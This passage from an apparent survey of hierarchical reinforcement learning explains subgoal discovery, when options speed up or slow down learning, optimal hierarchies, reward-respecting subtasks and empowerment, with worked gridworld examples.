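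Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations*, proposed a method that needs no graph. The agent keeps two sets of action values. One has separate values for each cell, and the other averages the values of all cells within a distance of two. In open space, the best action is usually the same in neighbouring cells, so the average is useful and draws on more experience. Near a doorway, the best action differs because the agent should move down from cells above the doorway and up from cells below it, so the average is little help in choosing an action.

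At each step, the agent scores the two sets by *free energy*, which here combines uncertainty about the best action with how far the averaged values differ from the separate ones. It prefers the set with the lower score. Whenever its preference changes as it enters a state, it adds one to that state's count. States with unusually high counts become subgoals.

The method identified the doorway in a two-room gridworld by the 40th attempt, with a third of all moves failing and sending the agent to a random neighbouring cell. It still found useful bottlenecks in grids of two, three and four rooms when half of all moves failed. In a nine-room grid, it found only some of the doorways.

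Mesbah and colleagues argue that graphs become unreliable under so much noise, but they compared the method only with counting visits, not with cuts or betweenness. Failed moves in their grids still led to neighbouring cells, so these failures would change how often the agent used each link but would not add links through walls.

The method also depends more on a task than graph cutting does. The agent's estimate of the best action differs between neighbouring cells only once it has learned something about where the reward is, and the start and the goal must be in different rooms. The researchers judged the subgoals by eye and did not turn them into options, so they could not show that the subgoals sped up learning.

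They tried the method in a continuous two-room world, where each move covered 0.1 units and a neural network estimated the values. The changes in preference became concentrated around the doorway over the course of 50 attempts.

### From cells to images

A robot's camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice. If every image counts as a new state, a record of 500 images forms a line of 500 nodes, each linked only to the ones before and after it. Cutting this line in the middle gives a normalised cut of 0.004, lower than the 0.0055 for a real doorway. L-Cut accepts a state as a subgoal only if it appears in more than 10 graphs, so it would reject the images beside this cut, but it would also reject every other image. Relative novelty has the same problem, because it depends on repeated visits. To use any of these methods, the agent must first learn which images show the same situation.

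Spectral methods have an advantage here because a neural network can learn the smooth pattern directly. The network takes an image and outputs a number for each eigenvector. Training pushes the numbers for consecutive images closer together, which reduces roughness without needing a list of links. A second part of the training objective keeps the patterns from becoming constant or copies of each other. The intrinsic reward is the change in the network's output from one image to the next.

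*Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) combined such networks with the cycle of exploring and recalculating. The options covered environments with various layouts effectively, and the agent earned rewards sooner even though it first had to discover the options. According to Klissarov and colleagues, this work included three-dimensional navigation, Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, and environments where both the goal and the layout changed. In practice, the options often stopped at random times because errors in the network's value estimates made it hard to detect exactly where a pattern ended.

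Most of the objectives for training the network assume that the agent can draw examples evenly from the whole environment, but an agent that has stayed in one room has almost no examples from the next. Repeating the cycle gradually widens the area the examples come from.

According to Klissarov and colleagues, two 2026 projects, by Shehmar and colleagues and by Chandrasekar and Machado, extend learned eigenvectors to continuous control, where an agent sets quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints. An ordinary Laplacian treats two linked states as close even if moving between them brings negative reward. Tse and colleagues (2025) used a representation that also accounts for reward along the way, and the resulting options explored differently around areas of negative reward. Tse and Machado (2026) proposed a way to estimate that representation's main eigenvector with neural networks.

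## When do discovered subtasks speed up learning, and when do they slow it down?

An agent can find a doorway before it has any task, but an option to reach the doorway may not be useful. Doorway options slowed random exploration in Machado and colleagues' four-rooms experiment, yet they sped up learning in several other experiments. These experiments measured different benefits, and the same option can do well on one measure and badly on another. An option can help the agent learn one task faster, reduce the computation it needs for planning, widen the area it explores, or reduce the experience it needs across many later tasks.

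In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) requires an abstraction to allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient for the agent to construct, and reduce planning or learning time. An agent that keeps its primitive actions can always behave optimally, so the question is whether its options save more time than they add.

Suppose an agent takes 20,000 steps to find and learn an option, which then saves 500 steps on every task. After n tasks, the net saving is 500n − 20,000 steps, so the agent breaks even after 40 tasks. If it faces only 10, it uses 15,000 more steps than it would have without the option. Options can also make some tasks slower. If the option saves 500 steps on half of the tasks and wastes 100 on each of the rest, the average saving is 200 steps and the agent needs 100 tasks to break even. Klissarov and colleagues treat whether the later savings make up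 for the initial steps as the central question about any discovered hierarchy, and note that an agent can reduce those initial steps by reusing old data or pretrained models.

### Fewer decisions, but more choices

An option shortens some solutions but gives the agent one more thing to consider in every state where it is available. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, put a number on this trade-off for worlds with predictable moves and a single rewarded goal. They measure how hard it is to learn from experience already collected as

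learning difficulty = number of actions × average length of the shortest solution

An option counts as one action, and running it counts as one step of a solution. The formula reflects value iteration, where each sweep compares every action in every state and spreads correct values one decision further.

In the two-room gridworld, an agent that always starts at S has a learning difficulty of 4 × 29 = 116. With the option "go to the doorway", it needs one decision to reach D and 15 more to reach G, so the difficulty falls to 5 × 16 = 80. If the agent can start in any cell, the option reduces the difficulty only from 64 to 63, because it barely helps when the agent starts in the right room but still adds a choice. Adding a second option that shortened no solutions would raise the difficulty to 75, which is worse than the 64 with no options.

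Li and colleagues measure the difficulty of exploration separately, by the probability that a random agent reaches the goal before its attempt ends. They tested both measures on four problems, including a sliding puzzle and a small Rubik's cube, with 32 sets of actions for each problem. Combined, the two measures predicted well how much experience four learning algorithms needed.

They then proved limits on how far options can reduce each difficulty. Options help less when solutions have few repeated pieces, which makes the solutions hard to compress. The limits also suggest that options help exploration more than they help learning from existing experience. Fixed sequences of moves, which do not respond to the state, can make either difficulty worse.

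In McGovern and colleagues' 1997 experiment, options helped credit assignment more than exploration. This result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' limits, because those limits apply to a whole class of problems and the experiment measured one favourable example.

### Correct options that slow learning

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent perfect options for reaching the four doorways of a four-room gridworld. The agent started in the upper left room, and the goal was near the lower right corner. They averaged each result over 50 runs and compared it with ordinary Q-learning:

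| Access to the four options | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| From the start, in every room | Slower |
| After 20 attempts, in every room | Faster |
| From the start, except in the goal's room | Faster |

Options available everywhere from the start caused the same problem as in Machado and colleagues' four-room environment. While the agent was still choosing at random, the options kept taking it back to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. After 20 attempts, the agent had learned enough about the values near the goal to avoid choosing options there.

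Jong and colleagues also tested whether the options caused the improvement when an agent learned them partway through a task. An agent that replayed its stored moves without creating options improved just as much, which extends McGovern and Barto's finding from their replay test. Much of the benefit credited to subgoals in earlier studies may therefore have come from the extra learning updates from replay.

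One remedy for poor exploration is to start every value estimate at or above the highest possible true value, which favours untried actions as the small penalties did in the boxes world. This prevented the options from trapping the agent but also removed their benefit. The agent learned no faster even with a perfect option that led straight to the goal, because it still had to try every inferior action often enough to rule it out.

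Options can avoid this problem if they replace primitive actions instead of adding to them. In another test, the agent could use only options when it was outside the goal's room and only primitive actions when it was inside. It learned very quickly because it had far fewer situations to learn about. But the designers had to know which room contained the goal. Without that knowledge, an agent would have to explore the other rooms before it could tell that they were safe to skip.

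### What an agent loses by finishing an option

Even a useful option can become the wrong choice while it is running. For example, an agent in the two-room gridworld might be heading for the doorway when a random event moves it to the cell beside G. If its option stops only at the doorway, the agent walks 14 steps back to D and then 15 steps to G, although it could have reached G in one step if it had been able to choose again after the move.

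Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separated two sources of this loss. One comes from how the agent acts, and the other from what it learned under the assumption that it would finish every option. In their small example, every step costs 1, and the agent's expected total reward is:

| Trained to | Finishes each option | Chooses again every step |
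|---|---:|---:|
| Finish each option | −12 | −11 |
| Choose again every step | −14 | −8 |

The original agent takes one fewer step if it can choose again at every step instead of having to finish each option. Retraining it on the assumption that it can do this saves three more steps. The retrained policy does worst if the agent then has to finish its options, so the agent should be trained under the same rule it will act under.

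Liu and Jing proved that, with a single level of options, an agent that chooses optimally among options it must finish never does worse if it is instead allowed to choose again at every step. This guarantee can fail in deeper hierarchies, where subtasks at different levels may have different rewards.

They also trained agents with eight options in a four-room grid where one allowed move in three could go astray. When stray moves ended in a neighbouring cell, the average number of steps to the goal fell from 28.9 to 23.4 if the trained agents could choose again at every step, and to 16.8 if they had also learned values for acting that way. When stray moves could end anywhere in the grid, the corresponding figures were 131.3, 104.8 and 69.1. In a simulated running robot, the gains were 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, both small compared with the variation between runs.

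Finishing options still helps exploration. Agents that chose again at every step from the start of training learned less well. In the example above, the agents that did best finished their options while collecting experience but learned values for choosing freely later. Choosing more often also takes more computation, which matters if each choice requires a long search or a call to a language model.

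### The best hierarchy for a set of tasks

These experiments judge options one set at a time. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, asked what would make a set of options the best possible one for a given collection of tasks. They considered every policy that an agent with those options could have, and scored the options by

score = policies that solve every task by a shortest path / all possible policies

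The higher the score, the more likely an agent guessing at random is to find the right behaviour. Reusing an option across tasks raises the score because the agent has to get the option's policy right only once. But each option also adds a choice whenever the agent decides what to do next, which lowers the score.

Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, while specifying one of five choices takes about 2.32. Suppose an agent in the two-room gridworld starts at S and must reach various cells 10 steps beyond the doorway. Without options, each task takes 24 moves, or 48 bits. With a doorway option, each task takes 11 decisions, or about 25.5 bits. Specifying the 14 moves inside the option takes another 28 bits, but only once for all the tasks.

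| Tasks | Bits without option | Bits with doorway option |
|---|---:|---:|
| One task from S | 48 | 54 |
| Two tasks from S | 96 | 79 |
| Ten tasks from S | 480 | 283 |
| Ten 10-step tasks within the right room | 200 | 232 |

The option is therefore worth having from the second task onwards if the agent keeps crossing between rooms, but it never helps with tasks inside the right room. Solway and colleagues proved that the options with the highest score also minimise the geometric mean of the number of random attempts needed to find a correct policy.

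The best hierarchy for a four-room grid divided the rooms at their doorways. In a simulation, an agent with options for reaching doorways learned faster than an agent without options, while one with options for reaching corners learned more slowly. The theory also applies to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three posts without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The best hierarchy there has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk.

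Calculating the score requires having the solutions to all the tasks in advance, so it can be used to judge options but isn't a practical way to discover them. The researchers' examples included a task for every pair of start and goal states, which favours bottlenecks because many of those tasks cross between regions.

### Do people choose the same subgoals?

Solway and colleagues tested the theory on people in four experiments. In the first, 40 participants learned the layout of a small town with ten locations, each with three neighbours. They never saw a map, only which locations were next to each other. They then chose where to put a bus stop they could reach from anywhere in one step. After adjusting for chance, they picked one of the two bottleneck locations as their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others.

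The next two experiments used a town with 19 locations and one central bottleneck. Ten participants had to name places on the shortest route between two points, in any order, and they tended to name the bottleneck first. Another 21 participants judged whether a given place was on the shortest route. Their correct answers were faster when the place was the bottleneck, whether the answer was yes or no.

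In the last experiment, 35 people solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with two equally short solutions. One solution crossed a single boundary between the theory's regions, and the other crossed two. Seventeen people usually chose the solution with one crossing, and seven usually chose the other.

The bus-stop experiment is the best evidence that people can discover bottlenecks, because participants in the two larger-town experiments regularly saw a map. Those two experiments show that people use bottlenecks in planning. None of the four experiments shows that people calculate the theory's score, and other theories can explain some of the same choices. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020) reproduced the preference for naming the bottleneck first with a model that groups places into clusters. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*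 (2023) proposes that people also weigh how much thinking a plan requires. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports that human-like preferences for subgoals emerged in neural networks trained to find routes.

### Why an agent can't just calculate the best options

Even with a complete map and a known goal, finding the best options can take an impractical amount of computation. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) studied options that each start in a single state and end in a single state. They considered two problems, finding the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of sweeps, and finding the set of at most k options that minimises the number of sweeps.

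In the two-room gridworld, value iteration needs 30 sweeps because the bottom left corner is 30 moves from G. A single option from the doorway to G reduces this to 18. Starting the option one cell to the right of the doorway reduces it to 17, the fewest possible with one such option. Testing every cell is an easy way to find the best starting cell for one option, but the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of options. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three starting cells from 200, and about 65 million ways to choose four.

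Jinnai and colleagues proved that both problems are NP-hard. If an algorithm could solve every case of either problem in time bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size, a large class of famously difficult problems could also be solved in polynomial time. No one knows such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though small cases can still be easy.

The proof uses the set-cover problem, which asks whether k groups from a given list can together include every item. Jinnai and colleagues turned this into a navigation problem:

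1. Each item becomes a state three steps from the goal.
2. Each group becomes a state two steps from the goal, and every item has a link to the groups that contain it.
3. An option from a group to the goal brings all the items in that group within two decisions of the goal.

Value iteration can therefore finish in two sweeps with k options exactly when k groups cover all the items, so any fast method for choosing options would also solve set cover quickly.

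If moves are predictable, algorithms can find approximate answers in polynomial time. One algorithm stays within a given limit on sweeps using at most about log n times the minimum number of options, where n is the number of states. Another uses at most k options and keeps the number of sweeps within a factor of about log* k of the minimum. Log* is the number of times you must take a logarithm before the result is 1 or less, so it grows extremely slowly. With base 2, it is 3 for k = 16 and only 4 for k = 65,536. If moves are unpredictable, the guaranteed limit on the number of options is little better than using every candidate.

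Both algorithms take more computation than solving the task directly, so they are mainly useful for checking quicker methods. In a four-room grid, the best options started close to bottlenecks, and options chosen by betweenness performed nearly as well when there were few of them. All these options ended at the goal, so the result supports bottlenecks as good places to start a long jump to a known goal, which is different from a doorway option that an agent learns before it has a goal.

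### Subgoals that take reward into account

The fastest way to a doorway can be a poor way to complete a task. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) built a two-room gridworld with a field of penalties between the start and the doorway. Each move into the field earned −1, reaching the goal earned 1, and the discount factor was 0.99. The best route avoided the field and had a value of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84.

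If an option is trained only to reach the doorway quickly, it goes straight through the penalties. Planning with this option was slower than planning with primitive actions alone, because the planner had to consider the option in every state even though it was rarely part of a good route.

Sutton and colleagues instead trained an option to maximise the task's own reward plus a value for where it stops:

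r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹r_K + γᴷ⁻¹z(s_K)

Here K is the number of steps the option takes and z(s) is the value of stopping in state s. In most states, z is the agent's current estimate of the state's value for the main task. At the doorway, z is set higher, to 1 in this experiment, which favors stopping there. The option continues only while continuing is worth more than stopping. This *reward-respecting* option went around the field, and planning with it was much faster than planning with single moves.

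The size of the bonus affects which route is better. Suppose a direct route takes 8 moves and incurs three penalties, while a detour takes 12 moves and incurs none. Taking the direct route reaches the bonus four steps earlier, which adds only 0.037 to the bonus's discounted value per unit of bonus, while the penalties subtract about 2.9. The direct route is therefore better only if the bonus is above about 80. Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in their gridworld. With a bonus of 1 the option avoided the penalties, with 100 it took the shortest path, and with 10 its behaviour was in between.

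In a larger grid with four rooms and unreliable moves, planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and options from option-critic, a method that learns options directly from the main task's reward. Planning with primitive actions alone was slow at first but eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value than planning with any of the four kinds of options, though this may reflect errors in the estimates.

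The comparison is good evidence that options for planning should account for reward along the way. It is weaker evidence about overall efficiency, since it counted only planning computation, not the experience needed to learn the options. In the two-room version, the agent needed about 20,000 random steps to learn a model accurate enough for near-optimal planning. The test also used only four eigenoptions, although Machado and colleagues had found that eigenoptions work better in larger numbers. And the researchers chose the doorways as subgoals themselves, so their method improves how an agent reaches a subgoal but only partly solves the problem of finding one.

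A reward-respecting option can still transfer to new tasks. The detour remains useful if the goal moves within the right room, but the agent must learn the option again if the penalties move. In a plain gridworld with no penalties, the option takes the same shortest path as an ordinary doorway option.

### When is a bottleneck a good subgoal?

A doorway is a good subgoal if the agent often has to cross between rooms, will do so many times, and can reach the doorway without losing much reward. The share of crossings needed depends on how many steps the option saves and wastes. If it saves 500 steps on each task that requires crossing and wastes 100 on each task that does not, it saves steps on average only if more than one task in six requires crossing. With random starts and goals in the two-room gridworld, about half of them do.

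The agent also needs to stop using the option once it is in the right room. It can do this by limiting where the option can start, as Jong and colleagues did, or by learning values that favour single moves near the goal. If random events often move the agent to another part of the world, it should be able to abandon the option before reaching the doorway.

An open grid may have no bottlenecks, but options for travelling between distant areas can still help. If the walls move often, an option for reaching a doorway may lead to a dead end before it has saved the agent as much time as it took to learn.

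The shape of the state graph is therefore not enough to identify a good subgoal. Betweenness can account for the agent's tasks if it weights each pair of states by how often the agent has to travel between them. If every task starts and ends in the left room, the doorway's weighted score is zero, even though it is the only connection between the rooms.

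## What is empowerment, and which states does it pick out?

An agent that doesn't know its future tasks can't tell which places it will often need to travel between, but it can look for states that leave it many choices. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a way to measure how much choice a state leaves. Its rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The paper motivates this rule with board games such as Othello, where players do well to keep many moves available, and with money and social status, which also widen a person's options.

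*Empowerment* is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent can send through its actions to its own later observations.

### Actions as signals

In information theory, a sender transmits a signal through a *channel*, where noise may change it before it reaches the receiver. Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's actions as the signals sent and its later sensor readings as the signals received. The channel is everything in between, including the agent's body and surroundings.

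*Mutual information* measures how much an observation O reveals about an action A:

I(A; O) = Σ p(a) p(o|a) log₂ [p(o|a) / p(o)]

The sum runs over all actions a and observations o, where p(a) is how often the agent chooses a, p(o|a) is the probability that a leads to o, and p(o) is the overall probability of o. Suppose an agent steps left or right equally often, and one step in ten goes the wrong way. Its new position carries 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits, of information about its choice. It would carry 1 bit if no steps went wrong, and none if half of them did.

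The mutual information between an agent's actions and the resulting states depends on how often the agent chooses each action. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chooses all 100 equally often, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, since the outcome is nearly always the same. But the agent can reliably reach either state, and the mutual information rises to 1 bit if it chooses the last action half the time.

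The highest mutual information that any choice of p(a) can produce is the *channel capacity*. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to observations. To look further ahead than one step, Klyubin and colleagues treated a whole sequence of n actions as one signal and the sensor reading after the last action as the signal received. The *n-step empowerment* of a state s is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ | s)

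where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions that start in s.

### What the agent could do

Because of this maximum, empowerment doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves, so a state has the same empowerment whether the agent in it is skilled, random or idle. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

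Another example from Jung and colleagues shows how much this matters. One action keeps the agent where it is, and the other takes it to a dead end it can never leave. Only one of the 32 possible five-step sequences avoids the dead end, so an agent that picked sequences at random would almost always end up there, and its actions would send only 0.2 bits. The starting state still has an empowerment of 1 bit, because the agent can choose either outcome. The dead end has an empowerment of zero.

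*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a hiker at the peak of a mountain, who could take any of several trails down. Klyubin and colleagues' measure captures this potential, which the paper calls *potential empowerment*. It uses *effective empowerment* for the information that a particular set of policies actually sends, as when the hiker walks down different trails on different days.

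The original definition also assumes that the agent chooses all n actions in advance and doesn't react to what it sees along the way. In a noisy world, an agent that can react may have more control than this definition measures.

### Calculating the maximum

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972 for communication channels, finds the best distribution over action sequences. It needs the probability of each observation after each sequence, and works as follows:

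1. Give every action sequence a the same probability p(a).
2. For each sequence, calculate d(a) = Σ p(o|a) log₂ [p(o|a) / p(o)], which is high if its outcomes are rare under the current distribution.
3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Calculate the average of d(a), weighted by p(a). This is the current estimate of empowerment.
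5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example with 100 actions, one round is enough. The unusual action and its outcome both start with a probability of 0.01, so d is log₂ 100 and step 3 multiplies the action's probability by 100. The probabilities of the other 99 actions barely change. After rescaling, the unusual action has a probability of one half and the others share the remaining half, so empowerment is 1 bit.

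Empowerment is hard to compute because the number of possible action sequences grows rapidly with their length. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps but nearly 10 million of ten. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses five steps for a four-room grid with up to nine actions per cell, as a compromise between seeing into other rooms and keeping the computation manageable. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a shortcut that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and then extends those.

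### Counting reachable cells

In a world without noise, each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so the agent sends the most information by making all the outcomes it can reach equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes.

Klyubin and colleagues began with an endless open grid, where the agent could move in four directions or stay put and could sense its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. That makes 61 cells in five steps, so every cell has a five-step empowerment of log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

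They then put a box in one cell and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent could sense its position:

| | Box cannot move | Agent can push box |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |
| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box blocks some of the agent's moves, so empowerment is slightly lower near it. A box that the agent can push and sense raises empowerment nearby, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different places. For example, an agent just to the left of the box can stay put for two steps, or push the box right and step back. It ends in the same cell either way, but only the push moves the box. An empowerment of 7.79 bits means the agent can tell apart about 221 outcomes instead of 61.

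If the agent can push the box but not sense it, the extra outcomes still occur but don't count toward its empowerment. Empowerment therefore depends on the agent's sensors as well as its surroundings. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) also treats sensing as a bottleneck on how much an agent can control its observations.

Klyubin and colleagues also mapped empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. With five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). With ten steps, cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so the agent could roughly judge how central a cell was by looking only ten steps ahead. But this works only if the area within reach resembles the rest of the world. Salge and colleagues point out that the relationship no longer holds in the box world when the box is beyond the agent's horizon.

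### Does empowerment pick out the doorway?

The two-room gridworld shows how much the answer depends on the number of steps. If the agent can also stay put, the numbers of cells it can reach, with empowerment in brackets, are:

| Starting cell | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doorway D | 9 (3.17) | 51 (5.67) | 151 (7.24) | 201 (7.65) |
| Row 5, column 5 | 13 (3.70) | 59 (5.88) | 117 (6.87) | 201 (7.65) |
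| Start S | 6 (2.58) | 21 (4.39) | 64 (6.00) | 201 (7.65) |

With a two-step horizon, the doorway is one of the less empowered cells because it has walls above and below it. The cell in the middle of the left room has open space on all sides, as do many others. Because 74 cells tie for the highest score, this horizon doesn't single out any useful subgoal.

With more steps, the doorway benefits from opening onto both rooms. It overtakes the mid-room cell at seven steps, when 91 cells are reachable from the doorway and 89 from the mid-room cell. At ten steps the doorway has the highest empowerment in the grid, just ahead of the cells on either side of it, each of which has 150 reachable cells. Betweenness ranked those two cells slightly above the doorway.

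Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern in a walled grid of 8 by 8 cells. They used a version of empowerment in which the agent learns policies that can react to what happens, and in which a discount factor sets how far ahead the agent looks. When the discount factor was 0.5, the agent looked one step ahead on average, and the door and the middles of both rooms scored highest. When it was 0.95, the average was 19 steps, and the door stood out.

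Looking too far ahead removes the differences again. In 30 steps, the agent can get from any cell in the two-room gridworld to any other, so all 201 cells have the same empowerment. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. They describe choosing suitable limits on sensing and acting as an open research question.

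A less precise sensor can help as much as a longer horizon. Suppose the agent can sense only whether it is in the left room, the doorway or the right room. From the doorway it can produce all three readings in one step, so the doorway's empowerment is 1.58 bits. The two neighbouring cells have 1 bit, and all other cells have zero. The doorway now stands out even at a one-step horizon, but only because the designer chose a sensor that reports the room, which is much the same as supplying a list of salient events.

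### Picking up and dropping off a passenger

Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for all 500 states of the taxi task, where L-Cut had also found subgoals. In their version, a fifth of the taxi's moves went in a random direction, so they could not calculate empowerment just by counting outcomes. Empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits.

Empowerment was generally high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. But when a passenger was waiting at a stop, it rose at that stop and in the cells up to two steps away. Once the passenger was in the taxi, it rose around the destination instead. In both places the taxi could do something it couldn't do elsewhere. The taxi also has to reach these places to complete its task, although the calculation used no reward and no information about the task beyond how the world responds to actions.

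The result for the destination depends partly on how the simulation works. After a successful delivery, the taxi returns to the centre of the grid and a new passenger appears. Jung and colleagues attribute the larger rise in empowerment at the destination to this jump. If the taxi stayed where it was, the destination might stand out less.

### Turning a high score into a subgoal

The simplest way to use empowerment is to move repeatedly to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment. With a ten-step horizon, this leads the agent from any cell of the two-room gridworld to the doorway. With a two-step horizon, an agent that starts at S stops after four moves, at row 3, column 3, because no neighbouring cell has higher empowerment.

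An agent could also look for local peaks in empowerment and create an option to reach each one. Each option has to end when the agent reaches the peak, because an agent rewarded on every step for its current empowerment would stay at the doorway, as it would with an evolved reward for being there.

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, distinguish seeking high-empowerment states from following the action distribution that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds. An agent that follows this distribution makes full use of the options in its current state, but it doesn't necessarily move to a state with more options. Once at the doorway, it would end up in different nearby cells on different attempts, which could help it explore.

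A high-empowerment state can also involve having an object. Ji and colleagues built a 5-by-5 grid in which some areas were closed to an agent without a key. An agent rewarded for empowerment fetched the key from the end of a hallway and then went to the middle of the grid. Being there with the key gave it the widest choice of places to go.

All these calculations require a model of what the agent's actions do, including in places it hasn't visited. If the agent in the two-room gridworld knows only the left room, its model shows no benefit in going near the doorway. Ten-step empowerment is highest in the four cells in the middle of the room, because the agent can reach all 100 cells it knows about from any of them. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is meant to identify good states once the agent knows how its surroundings work, and that it complements exploration methods.

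The box, maze and taxi examples show that high empowerment often coincides with places that people would consider important. But these examples only map empowerment scores. The researchers did not turn the highest-scoring states into options or test whether doing so would make later tasks faster to learn.

### Control without a purpose

Empowerment measures an agent's ability to bring about many outcomes, regardless of whether any of them is worth having. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state whose own empowerment is low. In the two-room gridworld, the goal G has a ten-step empowerment of 6 bits, tied with the three other outer corners for the lowest in the grid. The agent would go to the doorway and never collect the reward, although it could reach G from there in 15 moves.

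The measure also counts control that the agent has no other use for. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues imagine a creature in the dark that can produce a flash of light and see it. If evolution selected for empowerment, the creature would keep both its eyes and its flash, even if the flash served no other purpose.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, turned this objection into a calculation. In their example, a robot can give a person either of two kinds of control for three steps:

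- The person can flip any of seven switches, none of which affects anything the person wants. On each step there are eight possibilities, counting no change, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- The person can reach any of four goals. They can reach one of the four on any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, but the robot would make the same choice if it counted only final situations, because the switches have 64 possible settings (6 bits) while the goals lead to five final situations (2.32 bits).

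Ji and colleagues identified conditions under which empowerment helps with later tasks. They assumed that the number of states is finite and that each state's reward is an independent random draw with the same spread. The agent learns a set of policies from its current state, then uses the best one once it knows the rewards. They proved that its average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information those policies send. This is only a guaranteed minimum, so a state with higher empowerment can still be a worse place to start an unknown task.

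The guarantee fails if rewards follow a different pattern. If all the destinations within reach always offer the same reward as each other, the agent gains nothing from having more of them to choose from. In a continuous world, an agent may be able to reach a huge number of distinguishable points that are all very close together. Its empowerment can then be as high as you like, but if the reward changes smoothly from place to place, all those points are worth almost the same.

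## How do agents estimate and seek empowerment in large environments?

Counting reachable cells works in a gridworld, but not in a game like Craftax-Classic. This is a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft* in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off zombies. The agent has 17 actions, and each observation is 1,345 numbers. To calculate ten-step empowerment exactly, the agent would need the outcomes of all 17¹⁰ (about 2 trillion) action sequences from every state it might visit. If the actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the number of sequences is infinite.

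Most of these sequences are redundant. In the two-room gridworld, the nearly 10 million ten-step sequences that start at the doorway lead to only 151 cells, an average of about 65,000 sequences per cell. The agent needs only one reliable way to reach each cell. Methods for large environments therefore replace the list of sequences with a set of *skills*, which are learned policies that the agent selects with a code z. One neural network can hold all the skills because it chooses each action based on both the current state and the code.

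*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) treats a skill as a message sent through a noisy channel and the resulting state as the message received. The mutual information between the skill and the resulting state describes how many distinct skills the agent can carry out from its starting state. Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, a skill can react to what happens along the way.

### Guessing the skill from the outcome

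Suppose the agent starts in state s₀, picks a code z at random with probability p(z), follows that skill and ends up in state s₊. The mutual information between the skill and the outcome is

I(Z; S₊ | s₀) = E[log₂ p(z | s₀, s₊) − log₂ p(z)]

The designer sets p(z), so it is known. The other term, p(z | s₀, s₊), is the probability that the agent was using skill z, given where it started and ended. Working that out exactly would require knowing where every skill leads. Instead, the agent trains a neural network to guess the skill from the two states, and uses the network's probability q(z | s₀, s₊) in place of the true one. Adding and subtracting log₂ q gives

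I(Z; S₊ | s₀) = E[log₂ q(z | s₀, s₊) − log₂ p(z)] + E[log₂ p(z | s₀, s₊) − log₂ q(z | s₀, s₊)]

The second average measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct ones. It is zero if the network is perfect and can never be negative, so leaving it out can only make the total smaller:

I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≥ E[log₂ q(z | s₀, s₊) − log₂ p(z)]

The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*. Suppose an agent at the doorway has two equally likely skills, one that always ends in the left room and one that always ends in the right. The final room then carries 1 bit of information about which skill the agent used. If a half-trained network gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the estimate is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and it rises towards 1 bit as the network improves.

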